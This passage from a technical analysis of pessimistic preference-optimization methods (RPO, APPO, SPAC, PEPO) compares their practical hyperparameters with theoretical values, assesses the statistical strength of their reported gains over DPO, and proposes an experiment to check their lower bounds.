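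The user still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The language-model experiments, which use rankings of six responses, set them to 0.3 and 0.2. For pairs, the same levels would allow $a$ to be worse than $b$ by up to 0.69 even when "$a$ wins" is the only label in the prediction set. The worst-case objective for each pair would then be highest when the policy favors neither response. On the rankings, the trained policy ordered 66.6% of response pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO.

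## How are the coefficients chosen in practice, and what does tuning do to the guarantee?

Nobody can compute the theoretical coefficients for a language model, so researchers choose values by experiment. The table compares these values with the theoretical ones for four methods.

| Method | Setting | Value used | Value in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Weight $\eta$ | 0.005 | Falls like $1/\sqrt N$ and depends on the reward range and class size |
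| APPO | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | About 33 | Above the comparator's coverage coefficient |
| SPAC | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 1 | Of order $C\sqrt N$, or about 141 for $C=1$ |
| PEPO | Number of policies $L$ | 2 to 4 | About 73,000 for long responses |
| PEPO | Shift $\lambda^\ell$ | 0.1 | Different for every pair of responses |

### How the values compare with the theorems

Liu and colleagues trained two RPO models with about 7 billion parameters each, one on the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback and the other on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They chose $\eta=0.005$ for both by comparing losses on held-out prompts, although the theorem's $\eta$ would be almost three times as large for the smaller data set as for the larger one. They took $\beta$ from existing DPO recipes, apparently 0.01 for the larger data set and 0.05 for the smaller one.

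It isn't clear whether 0.005 is the theorem's $\eta$. In the derivation, the imitation loss has the coefficient $\eta\beta$. If 0.005 is $\eta$, that coefficient is 0.00005 for the first model and 0.00025 for the second. If 0.005 is the whole coefficient, $\eta$ is 0.5 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, so it is smaller for the smaller data set, when it should be larger. Barla and colleagues used 0.005 as the whole coefficient when they ran the method as a baseline.

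For APPO, Kang and Oh set $\lambda=0.03$, but they moved $\lambda$ from the penalty to the adversarial term, so its inverse, about 33, corresponds to the theorem's $\lambda$. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the data. A policy that makes each of its actions 15% more likely reaches a ratio of 33 after 25 steps. The conversion is rough because the practical loss averages the adversarial term over single steps, while the theorem sums it over an episode. Summing over a 500-step episode would increase 33 to about 17,000, but a policy would reach that ratio by making each action only 2% more likely. The theorem could therefore apply only if the reward class is restrictive enough to make the relevant coefficient much smaller than the largest trajectory ratio.

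To avoid the instability that the theorem's very large $\lambda$ can cause, Ji and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ with the log-sigmoid modification described earlier. Let $m$ be the amount by which the critic scores the model's own response below the recorded ones. The log-sigmoid multiplies the gradient of the adversarial term by $1/(1+e^m)$, which is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by $1+e^m$. By our calculation, the effective weight on the fit to the data is 2 at the start of a round and 3.7 at $m=1$. It reaches 141 only at $m\approx4.9$, so if rewards differ by at most 1, SPAC is far more pessimistic in practice than in the theorem.

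PEPO departs from its theory in the opposite direction. The probability that all three policies overrate a given reward difference can be as high as 42% under the earlier bound of $(3/4)^L$ with $L = 3$, which is far too high for the theorem. Barla and colleagues also replaced the pair-specific shift with a constant 0.1, because they regard the minimum over policies as the main source of pessimism. They saw no substantial difference when they varied it.

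A second PEPO setting shows the same pattern. Taking the minimum over whole responses led to so many rejected samples that generating and judging 805 answers took about 80 hours on one GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore tried replacing the minimum with the average probability minus $c$ standard deviations. With $L$ policies, the guarantee survives if $c=\sqrt{L-1}$, because the result is then never above the minimum. For example, if three policies give a response probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this rule gives 0.18. In practice, $c=0.1$ worked better, but in this example it gives 0.29, which is above the minimum of 0.2 and close to the average of 0.3.

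### RPO against DPO

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses to 200 test prompts that they had not used to choose $\eta$. They discarded unusable judgments and kept 150. RPO won 56.0% of the comparisons with DPO for the model trained on UltraFeedback and 54.0% for the other model, and DPO won the rest.

With 150 judgments, the standard error of a 56% win rate is about 4.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 64%. Ties appear to count as half a win, which makes the true error slightly smaller. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. Pooling both models gives 55% of 300 judgments, which is 1.7 standard errors above one half. Detecting a true win rate of 56% with 80% probability would have required about 540 judgments.

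RPO also did better than DPO in most of their other results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, the first RPO model beat GPT-4 on 21.0% of prompts, and the corresponding DPO model beat it on 17.3%. For the second model, the figures were 13.9% with RPO and 13.7% with DPO. In a test on school mathematics problems, RPO solved 49.9%, DPO 45.3% and the starting model 45.4%. That test used another version of RPO, which averages the imitation loss over the tokens of a response and gives it a coefficient of 0.2. RPO is probably somewhat better than DPO in these settings, but the evidence for any one comparison is weak.

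RPO also kept the log-probability of the preferred responses much higher during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of less overoptimization. But the imitation loss raises these probabilities directly, so they would probably be higher whether or not the learner had found a worst-case reward.

### APPO on simulated robots

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, each with 500 and with 1,000 comparisons, for 16 settings. Each comparison involved two 25-step segments, and the simulator's true reward determined the label. They chose data sets on which a learner fails if its rewards are random or constant. On other data sets, offline methods can sometimes do well with meaningless rewards just by staying close to the data.

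APPO had the best average rank among five methods, at 2.125. MR, which trains a standard offline algorithm called IQL on the same reward model that APPO uses, was second at 2.316. Each of the two beat the other in eight settings. The average success rate was 55% for APPO and 50% for MR, and the differences between tasks were much larger than this gap. The table shows results averaged over the two sample sizes for the four tasks where the methods differed most.

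| Task | APPO | MR | IQL with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 56% | 9% | 88% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 64% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Turn a dial | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Sweep | 22% | 87% | 98% |

On two of these tasks, APPO outperformed IQL trained with the true reward. Pessimism about the reward cannot explain this, because the true reward has no estimation error to guard against. Part of APPO's advantage over MR must therefore come from other differences between the algorithms, such as how they train the value function and the policy.

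Kang and Oh also varied $\lambda$. APPO learned successfully over a wide range of values, which is useful to someone who cannot tune, although a well-tuned value gave better and more stable results. The wide range is a little surprising because, in theory, the guarantee against a comparator disappears once the penalty weight falls below that comparator's coefficient. But the learner can still do well against comparators that the data cover better, and the bound describes only the worst case.

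### SPAC and the two ends of its range

Ji and colleagues report no experiment that varies $\lambda$, but two of their baselines come close to the extremes of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$, SPAC becomes SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer recorded responses over its own. With a very large $\lambda$ and a single round, SPAC becomes DPO. On the six benchmarks described earlier, SPIN averaged 60.6 after three rounds, compared with 64.5 for SPAC and 62.0 for DPO.

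An intermediate weight therefore did best, as expected if both terms matter. But DPO trained in a single run, whereas SPAC generated new responses and updated its reference policy in every round, so DPO repeated for three rounds would have been a better control. All results also come from one random seed.

### PEPO from 7 to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback, two with 7 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 34 billion. After each pass through the data, they measured how often a model beat its starting version on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes and then fell sharply. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then stabilized. This took three policies for the 8-billion-parameter model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models.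 They report that PEPO also performed convincingly at 34 billion parameters.

The 7-billion-parameter models got worse as the number of policies $L$ increased further, because each policy trained on less data. On a small synthetic problem with 20 possible responses, PEPO found the best response at every ensemble size tested, but it learned fastest with three policies. The theorem's formula gives 32 policies for that problem at $\delta=0.05$.

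The win rates given earlier for PEPO, χPO and DPO with an imitation loss have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. PEPO leads χPO by about 2.5 standard errors for both the Llama and the Mistral model. However, each figure comes from that method's best pass through the data, chosen on the same benchmark, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would exceed the true one by about 1.2 standard errors, or nearly 2 points. This bias affects all three methods, so it probably does not account for all of PEPO's lead.

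The baseline with an imitation loss also differs from RPO. Barla and colleagues trained it to imitate both preferred and rejected responses, to approximate the data distribution. In RPO, Liu and colleagues imitate only the preferred responses, which are a better target, so the comparison may understate how well RPO performs.

### Trying several weights costs little

Suppose a developer fixes a grid of $K$ weights in advance, trains a policy with each, and keeps one. The usual correction for multiple attempts replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$, which adds $\log K$ to $\iota^2$. With ten weights and $\iota^2=25$, this increases the bound on the gap by less than 5%.

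For the penalized max-min problem, even this correction is unnecessary. The proof by Liu and colleagues involves chance only in a lemma that limits how much better than the true reward any other reward in the class can fit the data. The lemma covers all these rewards at once and does not contain $\eta$. If it holds for a data set, the bound therefore holds for every $\eta$, including one chosen after looking at the data. Methods that draw new random samples for each setting, as SPAC does when it generates responses, do need the correction.

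But each policy has only the guarantee for its own weight. The table uses the earlier penalized bound without the KL term, for 60,000 comparisons, $R=1$ and $\iota=5$.

| $\eta$ | Gap to a comparator with $C=1$ | Gap to a comparator with $C=3$ | Shortfall relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
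| 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.76 | 0.01 |

If the selection rule might pick any of the five policies, the developer can rely only on the largest number in each column. All three are above 1, so there is no guarantee. Leaving out the smallest and largest weights lowers the three maximums to 0.42, 0.62 and 0.42.

Safety relative to the baseline is easier to protect, because its bound improves steadily as $\eta$ grows. A developer who tries only weights of at least 0.003 keeps the shortfall below 0.14, however they choose the final one. This assumes training solves each problem exactly. The argument doesn't cover tuning the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, because neither is part of the theorem's problem.

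### Choosing among the policies needs more information

To pick the best policy in the grid, the developer has to estimate each policy's value, and the offline data may not cover all of them. Suppose the developer scores the policies with an ordinary reward model whose typical error on the compared pairs is 0.05. One policy stays close to the data and has a true relative value of 0.10. Its coefficient is 0.5, so its score can be off by at most 0.025 and lies between 0.075 and 0.125. Another policy has a true relative value of −0.20 and a coefficient of 20, so its score can be off by as much as 1 and could reach 0.80. Choosing the highest score is greedy learning again, over a handful of policies, and it could select the worse one.

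Validation loss doesn't solve this problem, because it too is measured only on responses like those in the data. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate, and that higher losses often went with better win rates. This casts some doubt on how Liu and colleagues chose $\eta$, though their choice may still have been good.

The developer could instead keep the policy with the highest valid lower bound. This amounts to the adaptive penalty weight discussed earlier and has the same drawbacks, since the developer must know $\zeta$ and find each policy's worst reward almost exactly.

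Fresh judgments avoid the coverage problem. The developer generates new responses from each policy and asks people, or a judge model, to compare them with the baseline's responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the win rates of $K$ policies to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, takes

$$m=\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

judgments per policy. For ten policies, an accuracy of 5 percentage points and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1,200 judgments each, or 12,000 in total. No coverage coefficient appears in the formula, because the judgments concern the policies' own responses.

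These judgments are new data that the offline theorem assumes the learner does not have. If a policy wins more than 55% of its 1,200 comparisons, the developer can be confident that it beats the baseline more than half the time. The same conclusion would hold for a policy trained with DPO or any other method. The guarantee then comes from the test, although pessimism may provide better candidates.

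A higher win rate also doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. Suppose a policy's responses have a reward 1 higher than the baseline's on 70% of prompts and 3 lower on the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy wins 52.6% of comparisons, although its expected reward is 0.2 lower.

### A test that could check the lower bound

The experiments show that these methods can be useful regularizers, but not that pessimism is the reason. RPO's imitation loss trains a 7-billion-parameter model on preferred responses, many of them from stronger models, which could help even if the theory were wrong. Training on the preferred responses alone would have been a useful control, but Liu and colleagues compare RPO only with DPO-trained models and the starting model. For PEPO, combining several policies may help by averaging out their errors. In the comparison of sampling methods, the rule with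 $c=0.1$, which is close to a plain average, had the highest win rate.

To check whether the lower bound holds, researchers would need to know the true reward. They could take a fixed set of prompts, list 64 candidate responses to each, and define the true reward as a linear function of fixed features. Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model would then satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A policy would assign probabilities to the listed responses, so its true value would be a simple sum. If the confidence set were an ellipsoid, ordinary solvers could handle the exact max-min problem.

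The researchers could then run the exact and relaxed methods on the same labels and compare each method's lower bound with the true relative value of its policy. If a bound holds on 59 out of 59 independently generated data sets, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time.

Experiments could control coverage by making good responses rarer in the data. In problems hard enough for the bounds to be nearly tight, doubling $C$ should about double the exact method's gap and roughly quadruple the gap of a fixed-weight penalty. Changing one thing at a time, such as replacing the exact search with ten gradient steps or the linear reward with a small network, would show which approximation increases the gap.

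Some existing experiments have part of this design. Barla and colleagues compare PEPO with DPO and χPO on synthetic problems with known average rewards and controlled coverage. When the reference policy matches the data, χPO, like PEPO, does better than DPO, unlike in the mismatched example described earlier. But the comparison does not include an exact max-min solution, and it measures how good the final policies are, not whether their lower bounds were valid. Meta-World's simulator also computes the true reward, so one could check APPO's bounds by running each trained policy and comparing its actual return with the critic's pessimistic estimate.
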